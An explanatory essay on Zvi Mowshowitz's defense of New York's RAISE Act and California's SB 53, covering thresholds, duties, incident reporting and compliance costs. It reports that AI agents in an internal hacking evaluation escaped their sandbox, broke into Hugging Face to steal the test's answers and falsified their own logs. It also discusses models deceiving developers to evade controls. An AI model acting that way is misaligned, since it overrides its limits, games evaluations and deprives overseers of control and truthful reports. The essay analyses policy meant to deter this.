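# Zvi Mowshowitz's defense of New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53

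## Mowshowitz, the two bills and how they became law

In 2025 California and New York became the first American states to enact laws against catastrophic risks from the most powerful artificial intelligence models. California's law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Both are aimed at a small number of large developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They mainly require these developers to publish a plan for preventing disasters, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. Opponents in the technology industry said that such bills would burden companies, slow innovation and leave the country with different AI rules in every state. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, defended both bills and accused many of their opponents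 of arguing in bad faith.

### The writer and the posts

Mowshowitz came to AI policy as an outsider. The podcast Clearer Thinking describes him as a professional trader, game designer and startup founder. He had earlier been a champion player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, as Magic.gg's *Class of: 2007* recounts. On *Bet on it*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems, he described himself as a "rogue journalist about AI". He publishes about five blog posts a week. One is a very long roundup of the week's AI news, numbered "AI #121" and so on, and the others each cover a single topic. On the blog's "about" page, he warns that at this speed he can't check every fact and some errors will get through.

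Some posts carry the label RTFB, short for "read the bill" with an expletive in the middle. The idea is to go through the text clause by clause, asking what each clause would make somebody do, before trusting anyone's account of it. Three posts matter most for the two bills:

- Mowshowitz's *RTFB: The RAISE Act* (June 2025) reads New York's bill in this way. It quotes the main definitions, which make up most of the bill, then takes the duties one at a time and finishes with the penalties.
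- Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #14* (September 2025) answers a letter in which OpenAI urged California's governor to weaken SB 53.
- *OpenAI #15* (October 2025) is about subpoenas that OpenAI sent to its critics, among them a campaigner for SB 53.

Mowshowitz did not write a separate RTFB post on SB 53, so his defense of it is thinner. He makes it mostly in replies to OpenAI, in posts that also cover lawsuits, a political fund and the company's plan to become a for-profit. He refers readers who want a detailed answer to OpenAI's letter to Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who annotated the letter.

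### Why the bills cover only the costliest models

Much of the argument about burden concerns who has to comply, which depends on the definition of a "frontier model". Under the version of RAISE that the legislature passed in June 2025, a model counts if its training took more than 10^26 computational operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. A cheaper model trained to reproduce a frontier model's abilities, a process called distillation, also counts if the computing for it cost more than $5 million.

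SB 53 uses the 10^26 threshold without the dollar figure. It requires a detailed safety framework, its most demanding duty, only from developers with revenue above $500 million, according to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation. In *OpenAI #14*, Mowshowitz mistook that $500 million for spending on training and so described the bill as narrower than it is.

An operation here is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. That much computation would cost roughly $140 million on Nvidia H100s, a standard training chip of 2023 and 2024. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours, which rent for $2 each.

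In 2025, the two thresholds in New York's test were close to each other because 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million, so Mowshowitz could sum up the clause as "you spent $100 million dollars". As chips improve, that many operations will cost less, and a test that counts only operations will cover developers who spend too little to meet a $100 million threshold.

Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, Mowshowitz found in June 2025 that only one model, Grok 3 from Elon Musk's company xAI, had probably crossed the threshold. The number has surely grown since. He used OpenAI's o3-pro model for a forecast, which was that by 2029 about six American companies would be training frontier models and about six more would be distilling them at a cost above $5 million. A chatbot's forecast is weak evidence, but even if the true number is three times as high, the bill would cover a few dozen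 companies.

A cost threshold spares startups, which is a large part of its political appeal, but Mowshowitz's main reason for supporting it is that a general-purpose model has no single function that a regulator could restrict. Anyone who obtains the model can use it for anything it can do, and if the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can take it back. In a post about an earlier Californian bill, Mowshowitz concluded that only the developer, acting before release, can prevent a catastrophe without massive intrusion into everyone else's affairs.

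Cost serves as a rough proxy for danger, because the most expensive models tend to be the first to show a new ability. But a cheaper model may reach the same ability a year later, and the distillation clause in RAISE as passed covers only one of the ways that can happen.

### From a veto to SB 53

The same weakness gave California's governor, Gavin Newsom, a reason to veto SB 1047, the forerunner of both bills. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had carried it through the legislature in August 2024, by 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate. Like RAISE as passed, it applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Its demands were stricter than SB 53's. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* mentions compulsory shutdown controls and a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

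Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the veto message, which Mowshowitz reprinted with comments, Newsom wrote that rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

Mowshowitz did not believe that Governor Newsom wanted a broader bill. Weeks earlier Newsom had warned of a "chilling effect", and a bill that also covered small models would have been even harder for him to sign. Mowshowitz thought lobbying, worry about the industry and presidential ambition were more likely explanations for the veto. This is plausible. The Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm had co-sponsored SB 1047, also attributes the veto to pressure from industry and national Democratic leaders. But Newsom's objection still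 stands even if he did not mean it, because a model trained with little compute can be dangerous and a threshold based on training compute will miss it.

Mowshowitz was more alarmed by the alternative that Newsom seemed to favor, which was to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Every business that deployed AI would then face a growing list of rules, while developers could keep building dangerous systems without supervision. Newsom had asked Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, to help lead the search for a new approach, together with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Mowshowitz took the choice of Li as a bad sign and foresaw "one of the biggest regulatory own goals in history".

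The working group took a different approach in its final report, published on 17 June 2025. A press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, sums up that approach as "trust, but verify". The group recommended that developers report incidents and disclose how they handle risks, and that the law protect whistleblowers, but it did not endorse any bill. It also wrote that, since its March 2025 draft, evidence had grown that models could help novices make weapons of mass destruction and that people could lose control of models.

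In the weekly post *AI #121 Part 2*, Mowshowitz said his expectations had been low and called the group's report "about as good as one could reasonably have hoped for". He complained that the group treated transparency as the only tool available, and AI as a technology like any other. He still thought the compromise worth accepting, because a state that has learned what developers are doing, and has hired staff who understand it, can choose better rules later. He based this verdict on less reading than his verdict on RAISE, and wrote that he would not go through the whole report.

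Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, while the group was still working, and the finished bill follows its recommendations closely. The Center for AI Safety called it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. It dropped the earlier bill's shutdown controls and ban on risky releases, and Wiener's office stressed that it created no new liability for harm caused by AI. The legislature also removed a provision that supported the "verify" half of the slogan. As Brundage pointed out in a thread that Mowshowitz quotes, an earlier version of SB 53 would have had outside parties check developers' safety claims from 2030. In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on independent audits of AI systems, SB 813 and AB 1405.

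The legislature passed SB 53 in mid-September 2025, after Anthropic had endorsed it and OpenAI had sent its letter against it. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. In the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Li, Cuéllar and Chayes said that the law moved the state towards the principles in their report.

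The dispute with OpenAI continued after SB 53 was signed. Encode, one of the bill's three sponsoring groups, had also filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in a lawsuit against OpenAI, and OpenAI used that lawsuit to subpoena Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode. Early press reports suggested that the company wanted only evidence of links to Musk or to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. After the signing, Calvin published more details, including a demand for communications about SB 53. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the subpoena a routine step. In *OpenAI #15*, Mowshowitz replied that although subpoenas are routine, it is not routine to make such broad demands of a group that had only filed a brief. He called his own legal analysis amateur. The episode is a reason to distrust OpenAI's account of its dealings with the bill's supporters, but it has no bearing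 on whether SB 53 is a good law.

### New York's slower route

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. It passed on 12 June by 119–22 in the Assembly and 58–1 in the Senate. According to Mowshowitz's figures, nearly all the opposition came from Assembly Republicans, who split 24–22 in favor, while every Republican who voted in the Senate supported the bill.

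In New York, the governor's deadline to act on a bill starts running only when the legislature delivers it, and the RAISE Act did not reach Governor Kathy Hochul until December, half a year after it passed (Berman and Oberfield 2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that the governor can also negotiate changes to a passed bill, called chapter amendments, with its sponsors and legislative leaders. In June, Mowshowitz had got an estimate from o3-pro that the bill had a 65% chance of becoming law as it stood and a 15% chance of becoming law with such amendments. Hochul signed it on 19 December with amendments agreed, eight days after President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the expected date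 for the law to take effect.

| Date | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 (Wiener) | |
| January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 | |
| March 2025 | | Gounardes and Bores introduce RAISE |
| 12 June 2025 | | Legislature passes RAISE, 119–22 and 58–1 |
| 17 June 2025 | Working group publishes its final report | |
| Mid-September 2025 | Legislature passes SB 53 | |
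| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | |
| 19 December 2025 | | Hochul signs RAISE, subject to amendments |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | |
| 1 January 2027 | | RAISE as amended takes effect |

City & State (2025) reported that Hochul and the legislature essentially rewrote the RAISE Act, using SB 53 as the base and adding a handful of changes to strengthen it. The only text Mowshowitz read closely, the earlier version of the RAISE Act, therefore never took effect. SB 53, which he defended in passing and mostly by attacking its opponents, is now the model for the law in both states.

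## What the bills require and why Mowshowitz calls them transparency bills

Mowshowitz called RAISE as passed "centrally a transparency bill", meaning that developers would have to show what they were doing but would mostly decide for themselves what to do. The full text, available in the online AI legislation archive AGORA as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), supports most of his reading. He misread two definitions; one error made the bill look broader than it was, and the other made it look narrower.

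### RAISE as passed, clause by clause

The bill aims to prevent "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's frontier model causes or "materially" enables. The harm must also happen either because someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or because a model acts with no meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it.

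The bill requires both autonomy and crime, but Mowshowitz treated them as alternatives. If a gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a bank and stole $2 billion, that would be a critical harm on Mowshowitz's reading but not under the bill, because people were in charge throughout. The bill therefore left out most cybercrime in which AI is only a tool.

The definition also includes a causation test for harm caused by someone other than the developer. If a terrorist builds a weapon with a model's help, the harm counts as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it and the terrorist's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result of those activities. A different design, better security or better safety measures must also have been reasonably able to prevent or reduce the harm. Mowshowitz read this as a robust way of saying that a developer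 who triggers the provision "screwed up". That is fair, since a developer who had taken every reasonable precaution would not meet the last condition.

Developers would have had to report any critical harm, along with lesser "safety incidents" that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of one. These incidents are of four kinds:

- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request
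- the theft, escape or misuse of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them
- a critical failure of the developer's controls
- unauthorized use of a model

The developer would have 72 hours to report the event to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, giving the date, the reason the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Mowshowitz noted that 72 hours is the common deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches. He wrote a two-sentence sample report saying that somebody had gained unauthorized access to the model and that the company was now more worried about it happening again.

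The safety framework required by the bill must describe reasonable protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm", along with cybersecurity measures and a detailed procedure for testing whether people could misuse the model or lose control of it. It must also name the senior staff responsible for compliance. The developer must publish a version with trade secrets and other sensitive material removed, and give the state a fuller one on request. It must also keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and review the framework every year. Mowshowitz thought most of this so basic that objecting to it was "laughable".

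The developer must have all of this in place before deploying a model. The bill's definition of "deploy" covers giving outsiders access and also the developer's own use, except for training, development and evaluation. For example, a lab that used an unreleased model to do its own accounting would have needed a framework first. Mowshowitz took "deploy" to mean only giving outsiders access.

The same definition applies to the bill's strictest rule, which forbids large developers to deploy any frontier model that poses "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Mowshowitz commented on this rule only briefly, saying he thought nobody should release such a model anyway. He did not list a related duty to put "appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk in place before deployment. He was just as brief about the ban on knowingly false or materially misleading statements, which he hoped "stands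 to reason".

Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, by seeking a court order or a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Private citizens could not sue under it. Mowshowitz pointed out that the fines do not grow with the damage, and that they would be the least of a company's problems if its model had caused a catastrophe. He noted that the attorney general could act against an inadequate framework before anyone was hurt, but he expected the bill to work mainly through disclosure.

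### How the three texts compare

On 27 March 2026, Governor Hochul signed the amendments that replaced this text, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The table compares RAISE as passed with the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and with the amending bill published by the New York State Senate.

| | RAISE as passed | SB 53 as signed | RAISE as amended |
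|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models | All developers of frontier models, but the safety framework and the fines apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | As in SB 53 |
| Harm threshold | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident | As in SB 53 |
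| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblower protection | None | For staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | None |
| Compulsory outside audits | None | None | None |
| Release ban | Yes, if the model would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None based on risk |
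| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 and RAISE as amended share most of their wording. Both require a large developer's framework to cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It must also send the state, normally every three months, a confidential summary of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally. New York also requires the developer to file a statement of who owns the company, and prohibits it from operating a frontier model in the state if it hasn't filed.

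None of the three texts protects every employee who might want to raise an alarm. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post pointed out that the version of RAISE dated 9 June 2025, three days before the vote, no longer included the whistleblower protections in an earlier draft. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell 2025, San Francisco Public Press) reports that late amendments narrowed which employees SB 53 protects. "Illusion" is a little strong, because other employees keep their existing right to report violations. But SB 53 does not protect an engineer outside the safety team who warns of a danger that breaks no rule.

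### Whether "transparency bill" is the right name

The label "transparency bill" suits SB 53. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. The senator's office used the same label in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. SB 53 goes beyond disclosure by requiring developers to comply with their own frameworks. But each developer chooses what its framework requires and can change it as long as the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

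RAISE as passed fits the label less well, because a developer could disclose everything and still break the law. Describing weak precautions honestly would not satisfy the duty to reduce risk "appropriately", and the attorney general could ask a court to stop a release that posed an unreasonable risk. The court would then decide what those words meant. Mowshowitz knew that the state could act against a bad framework, and the word "centrally" leaves room for such powers. Still, a lab's lawyers would probably have worried more about the release ban than about the duty to publish. An opponent could reasonably have called the bill a safety standard, and its Senate sponsor also promoted it as more than disclosure. *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, a press release, refers to "commonsense safeguards". The amendments removed both the release ban and the duty to reduce risk,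 so the label now fits New York's law too.

### How publication is supposed to improve safety

Mowshowitz argues that when labs publish their plans and the tests they intend to run, outsiders criticize them, and the resulting pressure leads to better plans. Most of the labs already published a framework, so he expected the list of planned tests to be the main addition.

To show how little the bill dictated, Mowshowitz imagined Meta publishing a plan that amounted to "we don't run tests", in which the company would release the model's weights to everyone and say it was sure this would be fine. A lab could do that, he wrote, but it might not like what happened when people noticed, the risks materialized or the attorney general sued.

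The threat of a lawsuit came from the duty to reduce risk appropriately, which neither law now contains. Under SB 53, the imaginary lab would have to address all ten topics, but the Assembly's phrase "whether and how" suggests that "we don't do this" is an acceptable answer. If so, the lab would risk little more than embarrassment.

The evidence that publication leads to better plans is mixed. Outsiders do read the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores them on each criterion and gives OpenAI's framework 53% for transparency, and *Silent Revision* (2026) measures developers' undisclosed changes to their frameworks.

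Labs that responded by promising more are harder to find. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites an index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models came close to certain danger points. Mowshowitz's argument implies the opposite should have happened, though the labs might have retreated further if nobody had been watching. SB 53 may add to the problem, because a lab that can be fined for breaking its promises has a reason to keep them vague.

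### What SB 53 has produced so far

SB 53 made the labs' published frameworks legally binding on 1 January 2026, and the first public accusation of a breach came within six weeks. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop models with that rating from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

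OpenAI replied that only models that could also work independently for long periods needed the safeguards, and that it did not think this one could. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such independence. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The episode supports part of Mowshowitz's argument, because the Midas Project could make its accusation only by comparing OpenAI's conduct with a public document. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it makes no such exception for failing to follow a framework. A court would therefore have to decide what OpenAI's sentence meant, and a vaguer sentence would have been easier to defend. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that could have to pay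 it.

The law faced a larger test in the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped from their closed environment during an internal OpenAI evaluation of hacking skills. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the evaluation. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. On 10 August an official from California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold".

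In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why some incidents need not be reported. SB 53, RAISE as amended and a similar Illinois law all define a "critical safety incident" using the same four categories. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior and only if the episode shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to meet.

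KQED went too far in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. They wrote in July, when it was unclear whether the agents had hidden anything. In late August, outside investigators reported that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which strengthens the case that they were deceptive. The Office of Emergency Services did not change its position, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" reportable.

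RAISE as passed would probably have covered the attack. The agents acted on their own in a way nobody had requested, and the developer's controls failed badly. A large autonomous cybercrime is one of the two ways critical harm can occur under the bill, so a small one is good evidence of increased risk. OpenAI could have disputed that inference, but coverage would not have depended on finding an injury or proving deception. On this point the bill Mowshowitz defended was much better than the law that replaced it.

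Even when a developer reports an incident, the public learns little. A report under SB 53 contains the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state's first anonymized summary isn't due until 2027, so outsiders can't count the reports or criticize what they reveal. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

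The public knows about the Hugging Face attack mostly from the companies' announcements and from the outside investigators, whom OpenAI admitted on the condition that they not examine how well its safeguards had worked. Enforcement appears to have gone no further than Attorney General Rob Bonta's announcement that he is investigating the attack.

### The criticism that disclosure is too weak

Some critics had expected this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quoted Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough". Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) reported that technology industry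 lobbying had weakened the bill at the expense of safety and liability provisions.

The attack on Hugging Face persuaded others of this view. In July, Wiener told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was a strong law, but in September he told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits, would have covered the incident. That month he, Bores and an Illinois lawmaker asked the labs for an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026).

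Mowshowitz never claimed that disclosure was enough. He called RAISE as passed "insufficient on its own but an important improvement upon the status quo", and ended by worrying that it was too weak. His judgment that it was insufficient looks even more accurate now, and it applies more strongly to the two laws in their present form. The claim of an important improvement is harder to defend for SB 53, which has given critics a legal basis for holding OpenAI to its word but did not require the company to report the most alarming incident of the year.

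The best defense of SB 53 is that the state will learn enough from it to write better laws later. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They call the law a "critical first step" that should generate evidence about risks, and they want stronger outside evaluation and fuller incident reporting to follow. The assessment is not disinterested, because co-author Cuéllar helped lead the working group behind SB 53. If the law's purpose is to produce evidence, its narrow definition of an incident is a worse flaw than its small fines, because that definition keeps the evidence from reaching the state.

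New York may be able to correct that flaw without a new law. The amended RAISE Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", the kind of power Arnold and Llerena recommend. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power.

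## The objection that the bills burden companies and slow innovation

Much of the campaign against the RAISE Act was about startups. In June 2025 the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, asked Governor Hochul to veto the bill and called it "an eviction notice" for New York's AI startups, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. Brianna January of the Chamber put their number at 9,000. Mowshowitz replied that "exactly zero" of them would have to do anything, and called the claim "pure bad faith". He also challenged anyone who found the bill burdensome to name one thing it would require a company to do that was not worth doing.

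The figure of 9,000 is doubtful. A month earlier, the Chamber and seven other organizations had signed a letter to legislators, R Street's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), which put the number of AI startups in the state at "more than 2,000". The signatories argued that testing and audits before release would act as barriers to entry and fall hardest on "upstart model developers". The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned on its campaign page, *Stop the RAISE Act*, that early-stage startups "could be forced to shut down".

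### Which firms the bills cover

Every duty in RAISE as passed falls on a "large developer". The text on AGORA defines this as a company that has trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. The total includes only each model's final training run, priced at average cloud rates, so it excludes salaries and failed experiments. The table applies this test and California's to three imaginary firms, again assuming that 10^26 operations cost about $140 million.

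| Firm | RAISE as passed | SB 53 and RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|
| A startup that spends $2 million adapting an existing model | Not covered | Not covered |
| A firm that spends $6 million distilling a frontier model | Not covered, though its model may count as a frontier model | Not covered, because $6 million buys about 4% of 10^26 operations |
| A lab that spends $150 million training a model | Covered in full | Covered, but needs a safety framework only if its yearly revenue is above $500 million |

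Mowshowitz's post is misleading about companies that distill models. He stated the $100 million test correctly, but he also repeated o3-pro's forecast of about six distillers, such as Cohere or Databricks, as if a $5 million distillation were enough to bring a company under the bill. A company that spent $6 million on each distillation would have needed 17 of them to become a large developer. The distillation clause would mainly have affected companies already covered, by extending their duties to the cheaper versions of their own models. The bill was therefore narrower than Mowshowitz suggested, which helps his case.

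The lab with the $150 million model could well be a startup. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* cites Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, which has no revenue but is thought to be doing large training runs. RAISE as passed would have applied in full to such a company. "Zero" is probably right for New York's startups in 2025, but it isn't true of startups everywhere.

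SB 53 is more lenient toward this kind of lab. Its $500 million threshold refers to yearly gross revenue, including that of affiliated companies, not to spending on training, as Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI #14*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, lists the duties that still apply to a frontier developer below the threshold. The developer must publish a short report with each new model, giving details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

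Mowshowitz made the mistake while rejecting OpenAI's complaint about the burden on "small developers". His point is still mostly right, because most of what the short report must contain would fit on an ordinary product page, and the fines for breaking the disclosure rules apply only to the larger companies.

Some of the industry's objections were in tension. The Computer & Communications Industry Association signed the New York letter about harm to upstarts. In September, it and two other trade groups complained that SB 53 exempted small developers even though a small company could build a dangerous model, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. It is hard to think of a size threshold that would have satisfied both complaints, though someone could consistently want light rules for every dangerous model, whoever makes it.

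The bills could also harm startups they don't cover, if labs stopped releasing the models those startups build on. Mowshowitz's count of covered startups leaves out this harm. Engine's *Startup News Digest 08/15/25* (2025) argued that making developers liable for what users do would discourage the release of models, especially open-source ones. The AI Alliance, an open-source association, predicted "a de facto ban" on releasing large open-source models in New York.

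The objection has some force against RAISE as passed. Because nobody can take back published weights, the rule against releases that pose an "unreasonable risk" would have burdened open models more, and a cautious lab might have kept its weights private. But calling the bill a ban on open models is too strong, and so is the May letter's comparison to holding a carmaker responsible for every accident. Private citizens could not sue under the bill, and its causation test protected a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution against misuse. The amendments then removed the rule against risky releases, and with it most of the basis for the objection.

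### Whether reporting gets in the way

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that the RAISE Act's broad definition of a safety incident and its 72-hour reporting deadline would produce needless reports and distract labs from serious problems. Mowshowitz had "no sympathy" for this concern. He wrote a sample report that was only two sentences long, and he thought that waiting longer to report could in many cases have serious consequences.

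A two-sentence report is quick to write, but someone first has to decide whether an event needs reporting. Under RAISE as passed, even the unauthorized use of a model would count if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of critical harm. People misuse popular models all the time, and a careful lawyer would probably report the doubtful cases. If a lab filed one report a week and each took 20 hours of staff time, the total would be about 1,000 hours a year, or half of one full-time job. That is a small burden for a company spending $100 million on computing, though it would matter more if the hours came from engineers trying to contain a breach.

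California's trade groups objected even to SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline, because a company might not know all the facts by then. But SB 53 lets developers amend their reports later. The problem under the law so far has been too little reporting, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

### Frazier's case against vague duties

Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, made a more careful case in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act* (2025), published on the legal site Lawfare nine days before the bill passed. He accepted the aim of preventing catastrophes but thought the bill's methods were poorly suited to it. The bill would have required protections that "appropriately" reduce risk and forbidden releases that create "unreasonable" risk. Researchers have proposed many safeguards but don't agree on which are good enough, so a court would have to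 decide.

Frazier doubted that New York's institutions could apply the RAISE Act well, and he wanted one federal system instead. State judges rarely have training in AI, and later courts might feel bound by a mistaken first ruling. An understaffed attorney general might go after the smallest labs, which have fewer lawyers, and leave the largest alone. Labs couldn't know in advance what a court would find unreasonable, so they would protect themselves with ever longer test reports, which Frazier called "accountability theatre". He also said too few people could carry out the yearly audits in the draft he was reading, but the bill that passed had no audits.

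Two weeks later, Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston who is skeptical of most AI regulation, replied in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025). He conceded that Frazier's criticisms were not exactly wrong, but said they would count against "literally any law", because all laws contain some vague terms and all regulators have limited staff. A flexible standard even has an advantage when nobody yet knows the best precautions, because each company can choose precautions that interfere least with its work. Salib thought opponents should be able to describe a better law and give some reason to expect Congress to pass it, and he saw little sign of either.

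Salib makes the stronger case on whether the bill was better than no law, but he does less to show that its uncertainty would have been a small burden on companies. Courts can judge whether a driver or a surgeon acted reasonably because they have seen thousands of similar cases. They have no such experience judging precautions against a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Labs already face some of this uncertainty under ordinary negligence law, since they could be sued after a disaster with or without the RAISE Act. But the bill would have let the state act before anyone was hurt.

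That power also undermines one of Mowshowitz's stronger claims, that the bill avoided substantial costs for companies even if the state enforced it "maximally and perversely". He knew that the attorney general could seek court orders as well as fines, but he did not discuss what an order might cost. A hostile attorney general could have asked a court to block a release, and a delay of several months could cost a leading lab far more than the largest fine. The request might well have failed, but the lab's lawyers would have had to plan for it. The amendments largely met the critics' objection by removing both the release ban and the duty to reduce risk.

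### What compliance costs and whom it favors

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute used several leading language models to estimate, from the text of the RAISE Act, how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each later year. Rinehart took the wide range as a sign that compliance costs were unpredictable.

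Even the highest estimate supports Mowshowitz's claim that the cost is "a tiny fraction" of what these companies spend. At $200 an hour, 2,810 hours cost about $560,000, which is less than 0.4% of the price of a $150 million training run. The draft that the language models read also included audits, which the legislature later dropped. Still, these estimates are language models' guesses about a draft that never took effect, and nobody quoted here has produced a measured cost since SB 53 came into force in January 2026. New York's law should add little cost, since Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, found that the two laws differ only in "minor but meaningful ways".

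The burden is low partly because the labs were already doing much of what the bills require. Mowshowitz said so of RAISE, and Anthropic said the same when it endorsed SB 53, naming Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar practices. But a law that only requires companies to carry on as before can't improve much, which is a difficulty for the bills' defenders. Anthropic's answer was that competition might otherwise tempt labs to cut back their safety programs. If that is right, the main burden is the loss of the freedom to cut back, which will grow as competition increases and can't be measured in hours of paperwork.

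Some critics took up Mowshowitz's challenge to name a pointless requirement. Rinehart asked why a developer whose safeguards were working should have to keep test records for five years. Storing records costs little, and investigators may need them if a danger is discovered late. The Californian trade groups gave a stronger example: the summaries of internal risks that large developers must send to the state, normally every three months. They called the schedule unnecessary and warned that hackers or foreign governments might steal the documents. Such a theft could do real harm, though SB 53 lets a developer propose a different reasonable schedule.

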